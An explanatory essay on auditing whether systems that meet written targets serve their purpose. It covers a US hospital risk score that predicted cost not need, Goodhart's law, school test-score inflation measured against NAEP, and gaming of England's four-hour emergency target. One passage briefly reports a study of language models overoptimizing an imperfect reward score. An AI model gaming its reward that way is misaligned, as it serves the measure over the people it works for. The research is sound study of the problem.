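# Auditing the Aggregate Effects of Systems That Meet Their Written Objectives

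## Written objectives, purposes and aggregate effects

Schools, hospitals, insurers and the software they use mostly work to written objectives, such as a quota to fill, a rule to follow or a quantity to predict. Auditors routinely check whether a system meets its written objective. It is harder to find out whether meeting the objective still produces the result people wanted when they set up the system. That result often shows only in the combined effect of thousands of decisions, each correct by the rules. An audit of aggregate effects tries to measure this combined effect and compare it with the system's purpose. A risk score that American hospitals have used to pick patients for extra care is a well-documented case that illustrates most of the ideas an auditor needs.

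### A health-risk score in American hospitals

Many US hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose who gets one. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools at a large academic hospital. The team had the software's inputs, outputs and the quantity its makers had trained it to predict, which outside researchers rarely get.

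The software used a year of insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race) to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward everyone who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred everyone above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit from it.

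The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 percent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who tested the software's spending predictions for racial bias would have found almost none.

The study then compared illness among Black and White patients with the same score. It followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Patients who rarely see a doctor collect fewer diagnoses, so it matters that the study also used blood tests and blood pressure readings. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier studies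 that followed patients over time, the gap in long-term blood sugar alone implies a difference in mortality of about 30 percent.

Differences in spending explain the gap. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the authors point to other possible causes, including trouble getting to appointments because of transport, jobs or child care, mistrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, software that forecast spending accurately was bound to rank Black patients as healthier than they were.

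To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a different selection. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of the group above the 97th percentile. The researchers repeatedly swapped a White patient above that line with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share rose to 46.5 percent. The increase was so large because 97 percent of patients are below the line, including many Black patients with more chronic conditions than the healthiest White patients above it.

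People often cite the 46.5 percent figure loosely. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents it as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But the figure comes from a simulation that used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which isn't available in advance, and that never exchanged a healthy White patient for a sicker White one. The original study also included a more realistic test, in which new versions of the software were trained on the hospital's own data and checked on the third of the data that had been held back. The top group was 14.1 percent Black when the software predicted total cost and 26.7 percent Black when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This result is the better guide to what a hospital could have achieved by changing what it predicted.

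Doctors did little to correct the ranking. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who entered the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, while choosing those with the worst predicted health within the same score bands would have given 26.9 percent.

### The terms

The hospital case supplies an instance of nearly every term an auditor of aggregate effects needs.

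| Term | Meaning | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Written objective | The target, rule or training goal that a system must formally meet | Predict each patient's medical spending next year |
| Purpose | The result for which an institution set up or adopted the system, as its founding documents state it or the people it serves claim it | Find the patients with the greatest health needs, so that extra care reaches them |
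| Target measure | The number that decides success on the written objective, and which the system is therefore under pressure to improve | How closely predicted spending matches actual spending |
| Outside measure | A measure of the purpose that the system gets no reward for improving | Chronic conditions, blood tests, blood pressure |
| Aggregate effect | The combined result of many decisions, or of many systems, on a population, market or institution | Which patients get extra care, across the whole population |
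| Drift | A gap between target measure and purpose that grows over time while the system still meets its written objective | Unknown |
| Comparison case | An estimate of what would have happened without the system, or under a different one | The simulated exchange of patients; the retrained versions |

The entry for drift is "unknown" because the study pooled its three years of data. It established a large gap, but not whether the gap was growing. To show drift, someone would have to repeat the equal-score comparison year by year and find the difference in illness widening while the spending forecasts stayed accurate.

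An outside measure is also only a stand-in for the purpose. Ideally, a hospital would know how much each patient would gain from the programme, but that requires estimating the programme's effect on each person. Health systems avoid the problem by assuming that the sickest patients gain most. Counting illnesses gets closer to the purpose than counting dollars does, but it relies on the same assumption. If the programme itself made patients healthier, illness measured afterwards would also understate the needs of the people enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind.

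The purpose is also open to argument, though who should settle such arguments is a separate problem. These programmes exist partly to save money, so predicting spending is defensible. The authors grant this but answer that the programmes do not lower costs overall. They work by preventing the acute crises that put people in hospital, so even an auditor who cared only about money would do better to look at avoidable costs. In a version of the software trained on avoidable costs, 21.0 percent of the top group was Black.

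### Compliance audits and performance audits

The two kinds of check that produced such different results in the hospital correspond to what government auditors call compliance audits and performance audits. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the common standard of the world's national audit offices, defines a compliance audit as one that assesses whether activities, transactions and information comply with the "authorities" that govern the audited body. These can be laws, regulations, budget resolutions, policies, codes or agreed terms. A performance audit examines whether programmes and institutions work economically, efficiently and effectively, and whether they could be improved. It also analyses the causes when they fall short.

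A compliance audit of the risk score would check whether the software left out race, whether its forecasts of spending were as accurate as its makers promised, and whether the hospital applied the same cut-off to everyone. Nothing in the study suggests that the score would have failed this audit. A performance audit would check whether the places went to the patients who needed them most.

Compliance and performance audits also differ in who does the measuring. In some compliance audits, the audited body measures itself and the auditor tests the evidence, which INTOSAI calls an attestation engagement. In a performance audit, the auditor normally chooses the subject and the criteria, then does the measuring. An auditor can easily waste this freedom by using a programme's own target measure to judge its effectiveness. The result is in substance a second compliance audit. Under the standard,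 auditors should consider whether their criteria are relevant and complete as well as reliable. For the hospital's software, "predicts spending accurately" is a reliable criterion but far from a complete one.

Ragnedda and Ruiu see the same risk in the audits that AI regulation now requires. They write that the hospital software was "competently predicting the wrong thing", and an audit that begins after an institution has chosen the objective may simply certify that choice.

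### Goodhart's law

The hospital's target measure was a poor guide to need from the start, but other measures begin as good guides and get worse because people use them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, while discussing monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). Strathern's version is the best known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

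The simplest algebra treats the target measure as the valued quantity plus an error:

M = V + e

Here M is a unit's score on the target measure, V is what people actually value, and e is everything else that moves the score. The unit may be a clinic, an office or a person. Suppose that V and e are independent, that both follow a normal distribution, and that e averages zero. The best prediction of V from M is then a straight line whose slope is the covariance of V and M divided by the variance of M. Because V and e are independent, the covariance is just var(V), and the variance of M is var(V) + var(e). So the share of a high score that is real, on average, is

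var(V) / (var(V) + var(e))

If the two variances are equal, the share is one half. A unit that scores 10 points above average on M is expected to be 5 points above average on V, and luck or error accounts for the other 5.

An auditor who knows the share can correct the estimate, but the correction does not help anyone choose better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the corrected figure still contains only the information that was in the score. Every unit's estimate shrinks towards the average by the same proportion, so the ranking does not change.

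One forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that none of this is Goodhart's law. If basketball coaches pick players by height, height is an imperfect guide, but no worse than it was before they started using it. The objection is sound. Selecting on a noisy measure leads to disappointment, but the measure can only "cease to be good" if something changes, and in institutions that is usually effort.

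Once rewards depend on M, a point of e earns the same reward as a point of V, often with less effort. Gaming means improving the target measure by means that do not serve the purpose, which here means putting effort into raising e. Units differ in how much they game, if at all, and in how well they do it. Those that gain from it continue, and others copy them at different speeds, so the variance of e grows while the variance of V stays the same. If var(V) is 1 throughout, V's share of the variance in M falls from a half to a quarter when var(e) rises from 1 to 3, and to a tenth when var(e) reaches 9. A unit scoring 10 points above average was once expected to be 5 points better than its peers, and is now expected to be 1 point better. This is the simplest form of drift, and it happens while each year's scores look as good as the last.

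The problem gets worse if units take the effort they spend on gaming from real work. V and e are then no longer independent, because the units that game the most have the least time left for real work. The share becomes (var(V) + cov) / (var(V) + var(e) + 2cov), where cov is the covariance of V and e. If var(V) is 1, var(e) is 4 and the correlation between V and e is −0.5, the covariance is −1 and the share is zero. A high score then carries no information about quality. With a stronger negative correlation, worse units would tend to get higher scores.

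*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained to maximise an imperfect score, derives the same formula and notes that if independent normal noise were the only problem, true quality would rise whenever the score rose. In the experiments, true quality did not always rise with the score, and the paper concludes that some other mechanism, or a different kind of noise, was at work. An auditor who finds the outside measure falling while the target measure rises can draw the same conclusion.

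The effect of selecting on a measure also depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines how the correlation between measure and goal changes among the top scorers as selection gets stricter. With normally distributed errors, the correlation fades extremely slowly. If the errors produce huge values more often than the goal does, it can turn negative, so that pushing the measure further does harm. For such thick-tailed errors, the paper gives a rough limit on how selective to be. With an overall correlation of 0.9, picking fewer than about the top half can be counterproductive, and picking the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. By the same rule, the hospital, which put forward the top 3 percent, would have needed a correlation above 0.9995 between spending and need. That is a demanding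 standard even if the errors in spending turn out to have thinner tails than the rule assumes.

### Equal scores and unequal groups

The algebra also explains the main comparison in the hospital study. Let M be predicted spending, V illness, and e the error, M − V. Less money was spent on Black patients' care, so e was lower for them on average. A Black patient would therefore tend to be sicker than a White patient with the same M.

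A gap in illness at equal scores is not quite proof of a skewed measure, because noise alone will produce one when two groups differ in their average V. Black patients in the sample were sicker on average, with 1.90 active conditions against 1.20 for White patients. The best estimate of V for each person shrinks towards the average of that person's own group, so the sicker group remains sicker at every score. If the noise and V have equal variance within each group, half of the original difference remains even when the errors have the same distribution in both groups.

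The reverse comparison, of spending at equal illness, addresses this problem. Noise alone would leave the two groups with equal spending, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower. Errors in counting illnesses can't explain the difference either, because they would make Black patients with a given count somewhat sicker than the count shows, and so more expensive. An auditor who wants to show that a measure is skewed against a group should run the comparison in both directions.

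### Why checking units one by one can miss an effect on the whole

One of the hospital's files belongs to a White patient with three chronic conditions, and another belongs to a Black patient with five. Predicted spending was high for the White patient and low for the Black patient, and both predictions proved correct a year later. An auditor could check the prediction in every file against actual spending and never record an error, because the fault shows only when the auditor compares files with each other.

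The problem is even harder to see in individual cases because it is spread across so many people. After the researchers contacted the software's manufacturer, the company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients, by one measure. That is one condition for every 76 people in the data, a difference that became visible only when it was added up. The total also gave the company and the researchers a figure to try to reduce. When they tried predicting an index that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent.

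Comparing units with one another misses a different problem, which is score inflation that affects them all equally. Suppose a hundred clinics each use the same trick to add 4 points to their scores without treating anyone better. Every clinic keeps its place in the ranking. The variance of e has not changed, so the score separates good clinics from bad ones as well as before, and an inspector who compares each clinic with its peers will see nothing unusual. Only an outside measure for all hundred clinics together, set against a comparison case, would reveal that the average score rose by 4 points while the average patient was no better off.

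Errors can also accumulate across systems. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used risk-scoring tools, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. When hospitals all rely on spending, the same kinds of patient lose out everywhere. Some of the mistakes would cancel out if each hospital used a different imperfect measure, because one might pick up a patient another overlooked. An auditor who examines one vendor at a time will find that each product looks normal by industry standards.

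Measuring an aggregate effect does not always require a huge dataset. A follow-up study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability* (2025), tested a method called AEquity on the same choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. It reports that 1,024 patient records, balanced by race and making up about 3 percent of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three.

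## School tests checked against a second test

In American schools, the outside measure is usually a second test. States and districts use scores on their own tests to judge schools, and in some places to set teachers' pay or decide whether a pupil graduates. The written objective is a higher average score or a larger share of pupils above a pass mark. The purpose is for pupils to learn skills such as mathematics and reading. Pupils who have learned more mathematics should also do better on a mathematics test that nobody prepared them for, so researchers have checked the official results against such tests.

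### How scores can rise without more knowledge

A mathematics test uses a few dozen questions to sample a year of material, much as an opinion poll uses a thousand voters to sample a country. This works because pupils who do well on the tested topics usually do well on the rest. But test writers repeat topics and question styles from year to year, partly to make the tests easier to compare, and teachers under pressure to raise scores can learn the pattern.

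Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, give every skill two weights. The test weight is how much the score changes when pupils get better at the skill. The inference weight is how much the skill matters to the conclusion people draw from the score, such as "these pupils know more mathematics". Score inflation is the part of a rise in scores that goes beyond the improvement in the subject. If the score is a simple weighted sum of skills,

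inflation = Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ) × Δpᵢ

where wᵢ is the test weight of skill i, vᵢ is its inference weight, and Δpᵢ is the change in pupils' mastery of it.

Suppose a subject has ten equally important topics, the test always covers the same five, and pupils have mastered 50 percent of each topic. Teachers then move lesson time to the tested topics. Mastery of those topics rises to 65 percent, while mastery of the other five falls to 35 percent. The average test score rises by 15 points, but average knowledge of the subject stays at 50 percent. All 15 points are inflation, even though nobody cheated and the pupils did learn more about the tested topics.

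Koretz and Béguin call this reallocation, and distinguish it from coaching, which exploits unimportant details of the test. Questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers, so one guide to the Massachusetts tenth-grade test told pupils to look for triangles with sides in the ratio 3:4:5 or 5:12:13. A pupil who memorises the two ratios can answer many such questions without learning the theorem. Coaching therefore makes even the results for a single tested topic misleading, whereas reallocation leaves them accurate.

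Both are forms of gaming, and Goodhart's law applies to tests as to other targets. The field's reference handbook, *Educational Measurement* (2026), treats evidence from low-stakes conditions as insufficient to justify using a test to hold schools to account.

### A test the district had stopped using

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district that published each school's test results. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test, which the researchers call Test C, until 1986, and then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools, where teachers no longer had any reason to prepare pupils for it.

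The results are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national median for the spring of third grade and each tenth is one month of schooling. In 1986, the median school scored 4.25 in mathematics on Test C. The median fell to 3.7 in the first year of Test B but rose to 4.3 by 1990, so the published figures looked like a recovery. The median school scored only 3.83 on Test C that year. After the researchers adjusted for newer national norms, that score was 3.7, about six months below the same schools' results on Test B.

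The comparison shows that much of the gain on either test did not carry over to the other. Pupils had not necessarily become worse at mathematics when the score on Test C fell from 4.25 to 3.83. Teachers knew Test C in 1986 but had moved on from it by 1990, so the earlier score was probably inflated too.

To check whether pupils had tried less on a test that didn't count, the team gave about 135 other pupils a parallel version of Test B that also didn't count. Their scores came within one month of their official results. Practice on the official test a few weeks earlier could have hidden some loss of effort, but hardly six months' worth. The match also suggests that teachers were preparing pupils for Test B's general pattern, not just drilling the questions on that year's paper. The intake had not changed much either, since average minority enrolment in the sampled schools was almost constant.

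The researchers also wrote an open-ended test with the same content as Test B, and used two other districts to adjust for its difficulty. Pupils scored seven months lower on it in mathematics and three months lower in reading. The reading evidence is weaker overall, because in 1990 the median school did about as well in reading on Test C as on Test B.

A critic objects in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the study didn't name its district or tests. This is a weakness, since outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The researchers had to promise confidentiality to get access, and another of their main sites withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political risk of being identified.

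### Kentucky and Texas against the national test

Later audits avoided the secrecy by using public data from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Congress requires this test, which is given to a sample of pupils across the country. Each pupil answers only part of a large pool of questions, and there are no scores for individual pupils or schools, so a teacher has little to gain by preparing a class for it.

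After Kentucky introduced a demanding new state test in the early 1990s, fourth-grade reading scores on it rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, the usual unit for comparing tests with different scales. A review by Ronald Hambleton and colleagues found no gain on NAEP, according to Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, found that Kentucky educators credited the early gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

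The state also reused some questions, which allowed a further check. If teachers were preparing pupils for the old questions, the schools with the fastest gains should do relatively worse on new ones. Koretz and Béguin report a modest pattern of this kind in three of four comparisons in mathematics, and none in reading.

In Texas the rise in state scores was so steep that people called it the "Texas miracle". Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared the fourth-graders of 1994 with those of 1998 in reading. White pupils gained 0.31 standard deviations on the state test and 0.13 on NAEP:

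0.31 / 0.13 ≈ 2.4

The state test therefore showed about 2.4 times as much improvement as NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils had larger gains on the state test, of up to 0.49, while pupils of colour gained 0.15 on NAEP, so the ratio was as high as 3.3.

Ratios like these are easy to remember, but a small error in the NAEP gain can change them a lot. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimates that a two-year NAEP change for a single state typically has an error of about 0.045 standard deviations. If the Texas figure of 0.13 was off by that much, the true ratio could be as low as 1.8 or as high as 3.6. The difference between the gains, 0.18, would only range from about 0.14 to 0.23. In Kentucky the ratio is undefined because the NAEP gain was zero. An auditor should report the difference alongside any ratio, or instead of it.

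Klein and colleagues also found that the two tests showed different racial gaps in scores. On NAEP, the gap in reading between Black and White fourth-graders in Texas was one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than four years earlier. On the state test, it was about half that size and shrinking. Heavier test preparation in poor schools would produce this pattern, as would a state test so easy that the best pupils' scores could rise no further.

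In a smaller part of the study, researchers gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on the state mathematics test tended to do well on a second mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46. The correlation between school averages was 0.02, although averaging usually makes a correlation stronger. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, a critical review of the Texas research, points out that the 20 schools were not a representative sample, and that across all Texas schools state scores fell as poverty rose, as expected. That objection is right, and the 20 schools add little to the statewide comparison.

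The reviewers' other evidence matters more for judging Texas's progress. An earlier study from RAND, the research organisation where Klein and colleagues also worked, used all seven NAEP tests from 1990 to 1996, adjusted for pupils' backgrounds, and rated the state's progress highly. Education Week (2000) printed the study's unadjusted figures, in which Texas had the second-largest annual gain of 44 states and Kentucky was in the top ten. Klein and colleagues also found Texas gains of 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations in NAEP fourth-grade mathematics, well above the national trend. Texas pupils did improve, but by less than the state test indicated.

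### Whether a gap proves inflation

Education Next also argues that scores should rise faster on a test that matches the state's curriculum than on a general test like NAEP. The argument is a serious one, and the algebra above shows where it applies. NAEP has its own weights, which can be written nᵢ. The gap between the gain on the state test and the gain on NAEP is then

gap = Σ (wᵢ − nᵢ) × Δpᵢ

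The gap with NAEP equals inflation only if NAEP's weights match the inference weights. If the state had openly decided that five of the ten topics in the earlier example were no longer worth teaching, the inference weights would match the state test. There would then be no inflation, but the gap with NAEP would be as large as before.

A gap between two tests doesn't prove inflation until someone has established what the scores are supposed to represent. Klein and colleagues answer that reading and mathematics can hardly differ that much between Texas and the rest of the country. Their answer is persuasive for fourth-grade reading but less so for, say, the choice between geometry and statistics in eighth grade.

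A gap between gains on a state test and gains on NAEP is harder to excuse when it comes from question format, because a student who can solve an equation only when given four possible answers has not learned much algebra. In 2001 a panel of NAEP's governing board proposed that any growth on NAEP should be enough to "confirm" growth on a state test, because differences in format and difficulty could make the results diverge. Under that rule, a NAEP gain of 0.13 would have confirmed the Texas gain of 0.31. Koretz and Béguin object that the panel confused the design of the test with what it was meant to measure.

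Low effort is a weaker explanation for gaps in gains. Pupils may well try less hard on NAEP, but if they do so every year, the lost points cancel out in comparisons between years. Effort would have to fall over time to create a growing gap. A change in who sits the test can also distort a trend, in either direction. After Kentucky's reading scores rose on NAEP in 1998, critics suspected that schools had excluded more pupils with disabilities. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's own test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

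The widest comparison, by reardon and colleagues, matched 628 two-year changes on state tests between 2009 and 2024 with NAEP changes for the same state, subject and grade. They left out the pandemic years and every state that had changed its test or thresholds in between. On average, state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. An earlier study of 26 states found a gap of 0.08 between 2003 and 2005, and the Texas reading gap works out at 0.09.

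Sampling error can't explain an average gap across hundreds of comparisons. The gap could reflect better alignment with state curricula, score inflation, or both, and the paper doesn't establish how much each contributes. To separate them, an auditor needs to know which questions pupils improved on.

### Audit items inside the ordinary test

Koretz and Béguin propose putting the check inside the official test. Their self-monitoring assessment mixes the usual questions with audit items, which cover the same subject but avoid the test's usual patterns. Some audit items cover parts of the curriculum that the test normally skips. Others present a familiar topic in an unfamiliar form, such as a question on Pythagoras' theorem that needs a calculator because the answer is not a whole number. Pupils should cope if they know the theorem but will struggle if they only memorised whole-number ratios.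 Everyone sits the same paper, which mostly removes the problem of unequal effort.

To use this method, the education authority has to specify what a score is supposed to show, in more detail than most do. Someone then has to go through old papers, marking guides and commercial preparation books to find the patterns that teachers could be using. The hardest requirement is a baseline. Audit items may be more difficult than ordinary ones for reasons unrelated to test preparation, so a difference in one year means little by itself.

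If the audit items are in the test from its first year, the initial difference in difficulty between them and the ordinary items serves as a baseline, and a widening difference suggests score inflation. But nobody knows yet which patterns will recur in the test, and teachers can get used to the audit items too. Audit items added a few years later can target known patterns, but by then it is too late to measure the baseline. Testing agencies normally compare years by repeating some questions. Teachers may have prepared pupils for those questions, so this method can build the inflation into the scale.

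Koretz and Béguin suggest two ways around this. One is to check whether pupils struggle more with audit items in schools where official scores have risen fastest. That can show where inflation is worse, but not how large it is overall. The other is to find the baseline by giving both kinds of question to pupils in another state where the test doesn't count, which works only if schools there cooperate and their pupils try.

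Making every question unpredictable would be simpler in principle, but it would take an enormous supply of new questions and make scores hard to compare from year to year. Audit items also face a political obstacle, because everyone in the system benefits from rising scores and the items can only leave the gains as they are or make them look smaller. Koretz and Béguin conclude that the idea needs either a change in policy or an independent body with no stake in the gains.

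Koretz and colleagues first tried the method in New York. In the early years of the state's testing programme, its average score in eighth-grade mathematics had risen nearly seven times as much as its NAEP score. The state's education commissioner and the head of its education board said publicly that the results were misleading, and supported research on the problem. The researchers ran three trials in mathematics across three grades. They placed audit items in a trial paper and then in the real test. For the third trial, they used questions on parts of the curriculum that the state had never tested.

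In many comparisons, the difference between pupils' scores on ordinary and audit items was related to school poverty and to whether a pupil had scored just below the proficiency threshold the year before. Schools have the strongest reason to coach pupils just below the threshold, because a few more points will make them proficient. Other comparisons found no such relationship, but this may reflect a lack of data, since each pupil saw only a handful of audit items in the first two trials. The trials make it plausible that audit items can detect inflation, but they don't establish how to write good ones.

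### Real gains and later earnings

Inflated scores would matter less if test pressure also made pupils learn more. The best evidence that it can comes from Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob's *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011). The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required every state to test pupils and to act against schools that fell short. Some states already had such systems, so Dee and Jacob compared changes in NAEP scores in those states with changes elsewhere. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Dee and Jacob also found signs of improvement in eighth-grade mathematics, particularly among low achievers, but none in reading.

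Coaching for state tests can't easily produce this result, because it is based on NAEP scores. But the result doesn't show that state scores were accurate. Comparing two tests estimates how much of a reported gain is real, while comparing states estimates whether the policy caused real gains. A policy can therefore cause real gains even if state scores overstate them. Education Week (2010) reported a study in which state and NAEP scores rose together in nearly all cases, which is good evidence about the direction of change but doesn't establish its size.

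In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), David Deming, Sarah Cohodes, Jennifer Jennings and Christopher Jencks looked beyond test scores to college attendance and earnings. They followed Texas high-school pupils from the 1990s into their mid-twenties, comparing year groups in the same school that faced different amounts of pressure. Where a school risked the lowest official rating, pupils scored higher in mathematics, were more likely to attend a four-year college and earned more at 25. The effects were strongest for pupils who had been doing badly.

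Schools with a chance of a better-than-average rating instead put more low-scoring pupils into special education, which kept those pupils' results out of the school's rating. Those pupils later completed less college and earned less. The same rules helped weak pupils in some schools and harmed them in others. An audit that measured only the average effect for the state would have missed the harm, and so would a second test if the schools had excluded the same pupils from it.

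### Thresholds and NAEP results since 2022

States usually publish the share of pupils who are "proficient", which depends on the threshold as well as on what pupils know. If scores follow a normal distribution and half the pupils pass, lowering the threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation raises the pass rate to 60 percent. A 2009 federal study suggested that many states might have lowered their thresholds to meet the demands of No Child Left Behind. Most thresholds still fall between NAEP's "basic" and "proficient" levels, according to FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States*. A 2022 federal analysis found that the reading thresholds in Virginia and Iowa were below "basic".

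States change their test scales or thresholds often enough to interrupt any long audit. reardon and colleagues looked at 204 combinations of state, subject and grade, and found that 48 had a new scale or new thresholds between 2022 and 2024. Between 2013 and 2015, when many states adopted new tests, 170 did.

Results from tests that stayed the same also differed from NAEP results. Among the 129 combinations with usable data from 2022 to 2024, state scores rose by an average of 0.050 standard deviations, while NAEP scores fell by 0.002. A parent who saw only the state results would have concluded that schools were recovering from the pandemic.

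NAEP results are much less certain for a single state. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, and sampling error accounted for more than four-fifths of the variation between states' NAEP changes in those two years. Local scores can also swing widely. Education Next's *Hard Lessons from the New NAEP Results* recounts that Los Angeles's eighth-grade reading score rose by nine points in 2022, a gain the superintendent defended as genuine, and fell by eight in 2024.

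State tests cover nearly every pupil, so their strengths are the opposite of NAEP's, and reardon and colleagues show how to combine the two. In their recent data, when a state's own scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations more than average, its predicted NAEP gain was only about 0.02 above average. Predictions discounted this way had a typical error of 0.025, against 0.046 for NAEP's own estimates. An auditor could use them for years when NAEP is not given, as long as the relationship between the tests holds.

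The latest NAEP results are mixed. Kentucky was one of 15 states with a significant gain in fourth-grade mathematics in 2024, according to the Kentucky Department of Education's *Kentucky sees gain in 4th-grade math scores* (2025). Feinstein's *National Trends, Local Consequences* (2025) notes that twelfth-grade results released in September 2025 showed declines in reading and mathematics. A separate long-term version of NAEP has tested pupils by age, on paper, since the 1970s. Its scores rose for nine-year-olds and stagnated for 13-year-olds between 2022 and 2025, American Experiment's *New test results show growth for 9 year olds* reports. After cuts at the US Department of Education, its next results are not due until 2033, according to CSBA's *The Nation’s Report Card details long-term trends in math and reading*.

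## The four-hour waiting target in English emergency departments

Researchers in England have studied how long each patient spent in the emergency department and what happened to them afterwards. They cannot repeat an emergency visit to check a hospital's results, the way auditors can check a school's results with a second test.

In 2000 the government promised to cut waiting times in the National Health Service (NHS). From December 2004 every public hospital with an emergency department, also called accident and emergency (A&E), had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 percent of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the threshold to 95 percent in November 2010. The target was meant to give patients prompt care that left them better off, but it measured only whether the care was prompt.

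Hospitals had strong reasons to meet the target. From 2001 the government gave each NHS trust, the body that runs one or more hospitals, a public rating of zero to three stars. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror" because managers of poorly rated trusts risked public shaming and dismissal. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the 95 percent threshold in a given week was fined about $300 for every patient who had stayed longer than four hours, compared with an average income of $140 per emergency patient, according to Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*.

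The officially recorded share of patients spending more than four hours in A&E fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent between April and June 2004, even though attendance rose. In 2004–05, 96 percent of patients spent no more than four hours there according to official figures, but only 77 percent of patients in a national survey reported the same, up from 69 percent two years earlier. Some patients may have misjudged their wait, and many hospitals recorded times on old and unreliable systems.

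### Signs of gaming

Bevan and Hood describe five responses to the target in A&E that they count as gaming. One is visible in the waiting times. Thomas Locker and Suzanne Mason found in 2005 that the number of patients leaving in each ten-minute interval peaked at the four-hour mark. Without a deadline, that number should decline smoothly after the first few hours.

Surveys by the British Medical Association found that trusts brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could deal with them within four hours. A separate rule required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for patients they were admitting, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

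These tactics affect patients very differently. Extra staff during the measured weeks speed up care, but make those weeks unrepresentative of the rest of the year. A queue of ambulances can delay help for people who have not yet reached the hospital and so are not counted in its waiting times.

A spike can also come from false records. Inspectors found signs that staff in a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to meet a separate eight-minute target. Gruber and colleagues checked for this in A&E using the last digit of each waiting time, since unaltered times should end in each digit about equally often. They estimated that less than 1 percent of records were wrong. Their check would not detect plausible invented times, but 23 percent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12. Many of them would have avoided the fines if falsification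 had been easy and common.

No organisation systematically audited the waiting-time data, a gap that Bevan and Hood called the "audit hole". They concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine, or how much care had worsened where no target applied.

### Using the spike to estimate what would have happened

The target applied to all of England at once, and nobody had collected systematic waiting times before it, so Gruber and colleagues had no control group or baseline. They used bunching analysis, which economists developed to study how taxpayers cluster on the favourable side of tax thresholds. The method uses the parts of a distribution that the threshold does not affect to estimate what the rest would have looked like without it. Their data covered 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013.

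The researchers first counted the patients who left in each ten-minute interval of waiting time. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts, excluding those between 180 and 400 minutes, where they assumed the target had its effect. The curve across that gap estimates how many patients would have left in each interval without the target. They chose the lower limit by eye, at the point where the distribution changes sharply. They set the upper limit so that the surplus of patients relative to the curve before four hours equalled the shortage after it, because the target changes when patients leave without changing their total number.

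By this estimate, the target cut time in A&E by 21 minutes, or 8 percent, for patients in the affected range. Patients who would otherwise have stayed beyond four hours, but now left within four hours, saved 59 minutes on average. The average saving across all patients was 7 minutes.

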